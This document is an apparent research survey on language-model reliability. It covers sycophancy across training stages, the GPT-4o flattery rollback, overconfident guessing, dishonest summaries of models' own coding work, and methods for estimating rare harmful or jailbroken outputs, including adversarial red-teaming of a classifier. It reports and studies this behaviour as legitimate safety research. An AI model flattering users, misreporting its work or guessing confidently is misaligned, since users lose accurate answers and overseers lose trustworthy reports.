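Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that sycophancy, which is mostly blamed on preference training, partly arises earlier in training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, they compared 13 versions of open models from five families, ranging from pretraining to release, on multiple-choice questions.

An answer changes only if a suggestion is strong enough to overcome the model's initial confidence, so they measured the two separately. The gap is how far the model's own answer leads the suggested one:

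$$\text{gap}=\log P(\text{own answer})-\log P(\text{suggested answer})$$

The push is how much a suggestion reduces the gap. A suggestion with a push of 2 can make a model with an initial gap of 1 switch to the suggested answer, but not a model with a gap of 3. The second model looks more independent even though the suggestion reduced both gaps by the same amount. Its larger gap also makes its wrong answers harder to correct.

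When the suggestion came before the question, the pretrained models already gave it weight, and they gave a professor's suggestion more weight than an unreliable stranger's. Later training mostly kept this ranking and widened the gaps.

When the user objected to a correct answer without offering a reason or an alternative, pretrained models mostly kept to it, but every later version gave way more often than its pretrained parent at the same level of confidence. The released models abandoned more than half of their least confident correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their most confident ones. When the user named a wrong alternative, post-trained models switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly.

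Supervised fine-tuning sometimes did more harm than preference training. In the Tülu 3 family, the model yielded most after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO then reduced the yielding. In the OLMo 2 family, yielding increased at every stage. Li and colleagues also found that supervised fine-tuning caused most of the rise in agreement with stereotypes, so developers who audit only their preference comparisons may miss a fault in their demonstrations. The models in Yao and colleagues' main experiments had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and answered with a single letter. Models that reason before answering may behave differently.

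### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. Users soon complained that the updated model praised almost any idea. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), it even supported delusions and destructive plans.

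OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on May 2. It explains that the update combined several changes, including new uses of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

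A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward scores a correction 1 point above flattery, while user ratings score flattery 1.5 points above the correction. If the main reward has 80% of the weight, the correction leads by $0.8\times1-0.2\times1.5=0.5$ points. If each has half, flattery leads by 0.25. Neither signal has changed, but training now pushes the other way. (The numbers are invented, as OpenAI did not publish its weights.)

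Automated tests of the update's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone than sycophancy, and no test required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the users' reaction and later called this "the wrong call". The user trial was very unlikely to catch the sycophancy because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward, so if people like flattery, both would favour it.

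By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to:

- add tests for sycophancy to its release process;
- let problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the user trials look good;
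- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first;
- publish known limitations with each update.

The case is unusual because OpenAI itself attributed a failure in its deployed product to the feedback signal. It is still weaker evidence than an experiment, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, and published no comparison with a version trained without the new signal.

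### Have newer models improved?

Anthropic reports progress in its system cards, the documents developers publish about a model's tests and risks. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, it describes the model's sycophancy and hallucination as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, with a reservation about "wet blanket" responses, a phrase that suggests a model can overcorrect and become needlessly discouraging. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary, says Claude Mythos Preview did better than any earlier Claude model on nearly every honesty measure in its card, including tests of whether it accepted false premises or gave way under pressure.

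The card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also covers honesty about the model's own work. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a company blog post, reports that Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries in 4.6% of cases on a coding test, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. These figures are second-hand and come from one test, but the difference is very large.

Progress has not been uniform. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. None of these comparisons shows how much preference training contributed, because successive models differ in many other ways.

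Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages designed to invite inappropriate agreement and sent them to 14 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta. These included Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not the newest models. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 47.9%. A released assistant can evidently avoid nearly all sycophancy of this kind, at least when it knows nothing about the user.

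Many assistants store a profile of the user or earlier conversations. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Extra text alone does not explain the result, because a profile of someone else had little effect and 32,000 tokens of unrelated science and coding questions slightly reduced agreement. The users and profiles were synthetic, so the experiment tests how sensitive models are to profiles, not how often real users encounter the problem.

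The models also agreed most with users who seemed least willing to hear disagreement. Without a profile, the average rate was 34.2% for those users and 14.0% for the most open-minded ones. A release test with only polite, neutral questions would therefore miss much of the sycophancy that stubborn users encounter.

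## Do models fail where people expect, and do they say when they are unsure?

People usually check only the answers that look difficult or that the model seems unsure about, and accept the rest. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and its users have time to check the 200 that look hardest. If those 200 contain 40 of the mistakes, users miss the other 10. If the mistakes are spread evenly across all the answers, users miss about 40, even though the model is just as accurate.

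### Did feedback training make mistakes easier to predict?

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023: ten from OpenAI's GPT line, ten from Meta's LLaMA line and twelve from the open project BLOOM. Some were raw pretrained models, and the others had received various mixtures of instruction tuning, RLHF and safety training.

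The questions covered addition, anagrams, the geography of cities, science, and practical text tasks such as rearranging an agenda. The researchers surveyed people about difficulty and scored every question from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to fail it. Unscrambling "efe" scored 18, unscrambling "ngiotuq" scored 50, and adding two numbers of 20 digits or more scored 99. The researchers gave the models each question in 15 natural phrasings. A program sorted the 4.2 million answers into correct, incorrect and "avoidant", meaning that the model refused, evaded the question or produced something that was not an answer.

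People's sense of difficulty was a useful guide, since the models failed more often on harder questions. But the models did not become reliable on easy ones. No LLaMA model got 60% right even at the lowest level of difficulty, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. In science, however, GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

Larger, further-trained models gave more correct answers, but they also gave more wrong ones, because they had almost stopped avoiding questions. Zhou and colleagues measure this with the share of failures that are wrong answers,

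$$\frac{i}{a+i}$$

where $i$ is the number of incorrect answers and $a$ the number of avoidant ones. Suppose an old model gets 30 questions in 100 right, avoids 50 and gets 20 wrong, while a new one gets 60 right, avoids 2 and gets 38 wrong. (The numbers are invented.) The new model is twice as accurate, but the share rises from 29% to 95%, and a user now meets nearly twice as many wrong answers. Nor did the models that still avoided questions do so much more often on the hard ones.

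In a second survey, people judged whether models' outputs were correct. They rarely accepted wrong answers on easy additions and many anagrams, which take little effort to verify. They often accepted wrong answers on other questions, even ones they could see were difficult.

Most of the raw models' "avoidant" responses were text that did not answer the question. GPT-3, for example, responded to a request for a story with more story prompts. Such output warns users, since nobody would mistake it for an answer, but it doesn't show that the model recognised its own ignorance. After further training, explicit admissions of ignorance made up a larger share of avoidant responses, though not consistently. The study therefore shows that users lost a warning, but it doesn't show that training removed an ability to recognise hard questions.

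Only part of the study concerns human feedback. The six BLOOM pairs compare raw models with versions trained on instruction data, without RLHF. Only three pairs, all from Llama 2, compare a raw model with an RLHF version of the same size and pretraining. The trained models were also more accurate, and their answers changed less when prompts were reworded, so "less reliable" describes only some of the results.

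Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they recruited mostly non-experts, did not know how often people use each phrasing, and left out models that use tools or reason at length. They later collected dozens of similar failures from o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other 2024 models in an online document, but these are hand-picked anecdotes, and all of these models are now old.

### Elementary questions in 2026

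In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) wrote 544 prompts that most people can answer without special knowledge. Of these, 316 include an image. One prompt asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in 136 families of four, each with a seed prompt and three variants that change names, order or layout but keep the same logic and difficulty.

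Each of 18 models answered every prompt six times, without tools. If $c_j$ is the number of correct answers to prompt $j$, a family's main score is

$$\text{family pass\^{}4}=\prod_{j=1}^{4}\binom{c_j}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}$$

This score is the chance that four runs of each prompt, drawn from the six recorded, are all correct. It penalizes mistakes heavily. If a model answers three prompts correctly every time and the fourth five times out of six, the fourth prompt's factor is 5/15, so one mistake in 24 runs lowers the family's score by two-thirds. A second mistake on the same prompt reduces the score to 1/15.

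The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right but averaged only 85.8% on family pass^4. The table shows five of the 18 models. The columns for one prompt use the ordinary pass@4 and pass^4.

| | Single attempt | One prompt: at least one of four right | One prompt: all four right | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
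| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability, because in nearly every family at least one of 16 runs succeeds. That is a weak test of ability, since a success on any of the four prompts counts for the whole family. Results for single prompts suggest that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, does fail for lack of ability. Its chance of solving a prompt at least once in four attempts is barely higher than its chance of solving it every time, so nearly all its failures come from about 11 prompts that it almost always gets wrong. GPT-6.2 Sol can solve slightly more prompts, but less dependably. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that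 a model failed in all six runs and half from prompts it failed only sometimes.

A person would struggle to guess which prompts the models will fail. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one of their four prompts. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt. That prompt caused 78 failures in 108 runs, while the other three together caused 11. Someone who had tried one of those three would have had little reason to worry about the fourth, and another company's model would probably have failed it too.

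How hard people found a category of task was also a poor guide to how well models did on it. People did best on questions about images (84% correct) and worst on mathematical and symbolic ones (76%), while models scored 83% and 98% on these. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. People were most often wrong on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Models had trouble counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy.

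This can be consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding that human difficulty predicts models' mistakes, because they made that comparison within one kind of task at a time. A 50-digit sum is harder than a 2-digit sum for people and models alike. People also find a logic puzzle harder than counting the keys on a ring, but that is little help in predicting which one a model will get wrong. Users can therefore make reasonable guesses about a model's mistakes within a familiar kind of task, but those guesses may not hold for another kind.

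Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The model mostly misjudged positions or directions, or miscounted objects. Longer reasoning helped little with these errors. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its family pass^4 from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model solved a familiar version of the problem instead of the one it was given, or accepted a false premise. For example, it gave the textbook answer to a well-known riddle after the researchers had changed the key condition. Claude Fable 5.2 assigned these causes, and Gemini 4 Carbon chose the same cause 84% of the time.

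These figures don't estimate how often models fail at everyday requests, because the researchers kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it, and chose the variants in a similar way. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the prompts were written, so the prompts were not chosen for those models' particular mistakes, but newer models can share older ones' weaknesses. The choice of prompts may also have affected the reversal between people and models.

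People would not get a perfect score either. Four people attempted each seed, and the researchers kept only seeds that at least three solved. Even on those, individuals were right 90.8% of the time, less often than GPT-6.2 Astra was on single attempts. The researchers did not measure how consistently people answer all four versions. The study compares finished products, so it cannot isolate the effect of training with human feedback.

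### What hedging reveals

If difficulty doesn't predict failure well, users can look for signs of doubt in the answer. In Kelly and colleagues' data, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the prompts they failed, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. The rates were lower with a second model judge, but the companies ranked in the same order.

These rates don't show which model's hedges are most useful, because the researchers did not label hedging in correct answers. A model might be right 93% of the time and hedge on 39% of its wrong answers. If it hedges on only 2% of its right answers, a hedged answer has a 59% chance of being wrong and is well worth checking. If it also hedges on 39% of its right answers, a hedged answer is no more likely to be wrong than any other.

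*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) treats hedging as one of three signals of a model's confidence. The others are the probability the model assigns to its answer, which users normally don't see, and the confidence it states, such as "I am 80% sure". A model can be well calibrated on one signal and badly calibrated on another.

The best-known evidence that feedback training damages calibration is a pair of charts in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. They compare the model's hidden probabilities for multiple-choice options with how often those options were right. Before reinforcement learning, the two were close. For example, options to which the model gave 70% were right about 70% of the time. Afterwards the match was much worse.

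The RLHF objective suggests how this can happen. Suppose a pretrained model assigns 60% probability to one answer and 40% to the other, and the first is right 60% of the time. If the reward model scores the first answer 0.3 points higher, then with $\beta=0.1$ its odds of 1.5 to 1 are multiplied by $e^3$ and its probability rises to 97%, though it is still right only 60% of the time. Even a reward for correctness alone would push the probability towards 100%, because always choosing the likelier answer gives the highest average reward. After such training, the probabilities reflect how likely the model is to give an answer more than how likely that answer is to be right.

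That alone would not mislead anyone who sees only the text. But *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites 2025 research finding that the reward models used in RLHF often favour confident answers whether or not they are correct. Training on such rewards encourages a policy to sound sure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also report that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's.

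Developers publish little about how well current models' confidence matches their accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results, though they say they may have missed isolated cases. In the Princeton study, newer models' stated confidence was better calibrated but not consistently better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which users need to decide what to check.

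### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argue that ordinary training and testing encourage models to guess. They trace hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods that a model states confidently, first to pretraining and then to the way people grade models.

Some facts follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other birthdays, so a model that has not learned it can only produce a plausible date. Any model that assigns probabilities to statements can also serve as a classifier, by counting a statement as valid if its probability exceeds a threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that

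$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2\times\text{misclassification rate} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false. The misclassification rate is measured on an equal mix of valid statements and random errors. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements, and $\delta$ is a simple measure of miscalibration. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the second term is small, and pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small too. A model that cannot distinguish true birthdays from false ones must therefore often state false ones, even if its training text contained no errors. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

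A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no false statements. The bound allows this because the model no longer matches the statistics of its training text, which makes its $\delta$ large. Later training must therefore reduce this kind of calibration somewhat to stop the model from inventing birthdays. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, says that hallucinations are not inevitable, since models can abstain.

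Most tests reward models for guessing when they are unsure. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave at most partial credit. *Humanity's First Exam* uses the same kind of grading. A model that reported being unable to make out the overlapping keys in a picture would score the same as one that miscounted them.

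Kalai and colleagues propose charging for mistakes and stating the charge in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a chosen threshold. A model with probability $p$ of being right expects

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is positive only when $p$ exceeds $t$.

| Threshold $t$ | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
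|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

(The 2025 paper misprints the penalty at a threshold of 0.75 as 2.) The threshold should be stated because the right amount of caution depends on the use. A guess may be welcome in a pub quiz but dangerous on a sign giving a lift's maximum load, and a model can adapt only if its input indicates which situation applies.

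The later version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), uses two OpenAI models to illustrate the problem. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, so a ranking by accuracy puts it first. But o4-mini was the less reliable source of facts, because it answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer mistakes.

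Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple remedy on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, four leading models of 2025. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This reduced mistakes but lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty. With no penalty, each model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

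Without the remedy, the models abstained more as the stated penalty for mistakes rose, but not nearly enough. All four scored below zero when the penalty was 3 points and when it was 9, so each would have done better by never answering. A negative score with a 3-point penalty means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, even though it was instructed to answer only when it was more than 75% confident.

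These results establish that accuracy scores reward guessing, but the experiment changed prompts and not training, so it doesn't establish how much of the guessing in released models comes from developers chasing such scores. GPT-5-mini shows that a developer can release a more cautious model despite these scores. Human feedback could also make models more or less willing to guess. Rewarding humility may have made InstructGPT hedge too much, whereas a rubric that gives credit only for the content of an answer rewards guessing, just as a benchmark that gives no credit for abstaining does.

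### Training models to admit doubt

A developer can put the same incentives into the training reward. Suppose a model gives an answer and a confidence $q$, and let $y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not. A reward of $y$ alone ignores $q$, so overconfidence costs nothing. Subtracting the squared error $(q-y)^2$, the quantity behind the Brier score, changes this. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

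$$\mathbb{E}\big[y-(q-y)^2\big]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The model gets the most reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. Both parts of the reward are necessary, because a model trained on the squared error alone could get the maximum by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) tested several reward functions. Models rewarded only for correctness were the most overconfident, while rewards based on the Brier score produced well-calibrated confidence. This pattern held across several datasets and models, except for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a set of mathematics problems, where many answers had an invalid format.

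*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" substantially reduced wrong answers without badly hurting performance, particularly in larger models. The size of the reward matters because a model learns only from the questions it attempts. If abstaining earns 0.5 points and a small model is right 20% of the time, it does best by abstaining on almost every question, which leaves it little chance to improve. This may be why larger models, which start out more accurate, benefited more.

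Both experiments used answers that a program could check, so neither tested human feedback. Fallible reviewers would weaken the incentive to abstain. Suppose a wrong answer loses 3 points, but reviewers accept 40% of wrong answers and give them full credit. Even if they accept every right answer, guessing raises a model's expected score once its confidence exceeds 58%, instead of 75%. If they accept 65% of wrong answers, as they might after a model has learned to argue well, the threshold falls to 29%.

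Rewarding stated confidence has a similar problem. If $y$ records approval instead of correctness, the reward is highest when $q$ equals the chance of approval. A model that is right half the time but gets approval for 65% of its answers would learn to state 65% confidence.

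## How can rare failures be found and their frequency bounded?

Rare harms barely affect an average score, so Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately. An average also doesn't reflect how serious the mistakes are. If two models each write correct drug plans 99.9% of the time, they get the same score even if one model's mistakes are misspelled brand names and the other's are fatal doses. A severity-weighted safety score would distinguish them, but only if the test is large enough for a fatal dose to appear.

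### How much a clean test proves

If a model fails each trial independently with probability $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on the failure rate:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ trials with no failures, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05$, which is about 2.996.

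| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures per day at that rate, with a million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

If a model passes all 3,000 trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. At a million queries a day, that rate would mean 1,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show that. A single failure in $n$ trials raises the limit from about $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$.

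The rule assumes that someone notices every failure. In Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, people accepted about 65% of the trained model's wrong answers. If reviewers catch only the other 35% of failures, the limit becomes $3/(0.35\,n)$, so the failure rate could be as high as 0.29% even if they notice no failures in 3,000 trials.

The trials also have to be independent. Running 100 prompts 30 times each gives 3,000 trials, but if the model always passes or always fails a given prompt, the repeats add no information. If no trial fails, the test then shows only that the model fails on fewer than about 3% of prompts.

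The weakest assumption is that the test resembles real use, since edge cases are the inputs a test is most likely to leave out. Suppose unusual combinations of requirements make up 1% of real requests, and the model fails on half of them. If the test contains none of these combinations, it will show no failures however large it gets, while the real failure rate is 0.5%, five times the limit that 3,000 trials seemed to establish.

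Engineers test mechanical parts under harsher conditions than normal so that rare failures appear sooner. Pan and colleagues recommend doing the same with AI systems, for example by injecting errors into inputs or breaking the tools an agent uses. However, the failure rate under stress is not the rate in ordinary use.

### People searching for failures

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, made an early direct attempt to train a system that almost never fails. They chose a task in which people can easily recognise a failure. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, which was not supposed to describe an injury to any character. A classifier trained on human labels blocked sentences that seemed to describe one. The researchers treated any injury the classifier missed as a stand-in for a catastrophe.

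The researchers then paid contractors to write descriptions of injuries that the classifier would miss, and retrained it on the successful attempts. They used GPT-3 to paraphrase these attempts and produce more examples. In a later round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements. Training on failures that someone deliberately searched for is called adversarial training.

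| | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a missed injury, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a missed injury, without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed among 2,447 in ordinary continuations | 2 | 2 |

Finding a failure took about twice as long, but there was no sign that failures had become rarer in ordinary continuations. The test was too small to show whether they had, even though contractors labelled 100,033 continuations to find 2,447 injuries. The classifier missed two of these, which is consistent with a miss rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%. A classifier with a tenth of the miss rate would probably have missed none, and a difference between two misses and none could easily be chance.

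The miss rate was low largely because the threshold was strict. The classifier blocked any continuation to which it assigned more than about a 0.2% chance of describing an injury, so it also rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations. Readers noticed almost no loss of quality, because a story can continue in many ways. Rejecting a quarter of correct drug plans would be a much greater loss, and Ziegler and colleagues say that other open-ended tasks need testing.

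The search times also depend on who is searching. Contractors tended to submit borderline cases, such as a sentence that only implied a character had died. When the researchers used the tool themselves, they found more blatant injuries.

Redwood Research had originally hoped to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury, but it acknowledged in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022) that it had fallen short.

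Ziegler and colleagues called for better ways to measure very low failure rates, and several groups have since developed some. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the subject as in its infancy.

### Forecasting from the most failure-prone prompts

A pass-or-fail result doesn't show how likely a prompt is to cause a failure. Two prompts may both pass a test even though one has a 2% chance of causing a failure and the other a one-in-a-billion chance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls this chance the prompt's elicitation probability, and uses the highest probabilities in a small test to predict the highest among far more prompts.

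Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues convert each probability $p$ into a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$. Drawing on extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, they assume that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above $\psi$ falls in a straight line, $a\psi+b$. Setting that share to $1/n$ gives

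$$-\log Q(n) = A\,n^{-c}$$

where $c=-1/a$ and $A=e^{b/a}$. They estimate the line from the ten highest scores in the test.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1%. As $n$ rises from 100 to 1,000, $-\log Q$ falls from 6.9 to 4.6, which is two-thirds of its value, and it should fall by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in $n$. The forecast probability for the worst prompt is then 4.6% in 10,000 prompts, 13% in 100,000, and 26% in a million.

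Many weak prompts can also add up. If each of $n$ prompts receives one answer, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

If 100,000 prompts each have a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous because they give developers false confidence.

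Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, which researchers can compute without sampling answers, but real failures can take many forms. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, the method was right 75% of the time when predicting whether any request would have more than a 50% chance of succeeding.

A forecast based on ten prompts is also sensitive to each of them. In the example above, if the one-in-1,000 value had been 0.5% or 2% instead of 1%, the one-in-a-million forecast would have been 9% or 49% instead of 26%. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000 and assumed that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. The method therefore accounts for the larger number of prompts in deployment, but not for people who change their requests after seeing what fails.

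### Estimating rates too low to observe

The forecasts need accurate elicitation probabilities, which can take thousands of samples per prompt to estimate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B's default answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but at least one of 10,000 sampled answers was harmful for 74% of them.

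To need fewer samples, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activations to create a version that misbehaves more often, sampled answers from it, and corrected for the change:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{altered}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is one of $k$ sampled answers, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 if a judge calls it harmful and 0 if not. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. Then 500 samples from it have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answers. If the altered model gives harmful answers 10% of the time, 500 samples from it contain about 50. If each of those 50 is 1,000 times less likely under the original model than under the altered one, each counts for 0.001, and the estimate of the original model's rate is $50\times0.001/500$, or one in 10,000.

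The method used 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and its estimates generally matched. It also worked for sycophancy and hallucination on harmless but leading questions. But the comparison used 10,000 ordinary samples per request, so it can't confirm estimates much below 1 in 10,000. Some of the published estimates are far smaller, including one of about 1 in 200 billion.

Rewording a request can greatly change the risk of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times, without trying to make harmful answers more likely. In one case, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% for the worst paraphrase. A low estimate for one wording is therefore poor evidence that other wordings of the same request are also low-risk.

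They used 30% of the paraphrases to accurately predict the worst risk among the other 70%. However, they split the paraphrases at random, so different wordings of the same request probably appeared in both groups. Predicting the risk of entirely new requests would be harder.

Importance sampling becomes unreliable when the altered model rarely produces some of the original model's failures, a problem that *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls under-coverage. The sample usually misses those failures, which makes the estimate too low. When one does appear, its huge weight can make the estimate far too high.

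*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate failure rates without altering the model. The method pauses many answers partway through, copies those that seem to be heading towards failure, and drops some of the others. Suppose 2 of 100 half-written answers look suspicious, and each answer represents 1% of the total probability. The method might continue 50 copies of the suspicious pair and 50 of the other answers. The suspicious copies share the pair's 2%, so each represents 0.04%. If five of them end in failure and none of the other answers do, the estimated failure rate is 0.2%. Choosing the suspicious answers poorly makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it.

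Liu and colleagues estimated how often a small model wrote a toxic story, then lowered the threshold for toxicity and reused the same samples to estimate the new rate. The true rate rose to 0.029%. Their estimates were mostly within 2% of it, while the estimate from Angell and colleagues' method was 58% too low. Accuracy after such a change matters because developers often revise what they count as harmful.

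But single runs were unreliable. For a different story with a true toxicity rate of 0.00124%, one version of the method averaged 0.00125% over 40 runs, but the standard deviation between runs was 0.00207%, larger than the rate itself. This version needed about half as many samples as ordinary sampling, which is useful, but measuring one-in-a-million failures would still take a very large number of samples.

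### When nobody can find a failing input

The methods above sample different answers to a fixed prompt. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, instead fixed how the model answers and asked how often a random input would produce a given output. In general form, low-probability estimation means estimating

$$P_{x\sim D}\big[C(M(x))=1\big]$$

where $D$ is a specified distribution of inputs, $M(x)$ is the model's output, and $C$ is 1 for the outputs of concern.

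Importance sampling works here too, by searching for inputs that cause the output, but it fails if the search finds none. Wu and Hilton therefore tried working from the model's internal activations. They recorded the activations for $n$ ordinary inputs and split each into two parts, $a$ and $b$, with $a$ lying in a direction that favours the target output. Then they combined every $a$ with every $b$:

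$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n^2}\,\#\big\{(i,j): a_i+b_j \text{ produces the target output}\big\}$$

With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, enough to detect some events that no recorded input caused. The method relies on the two parts being independent, which is only approximately true.

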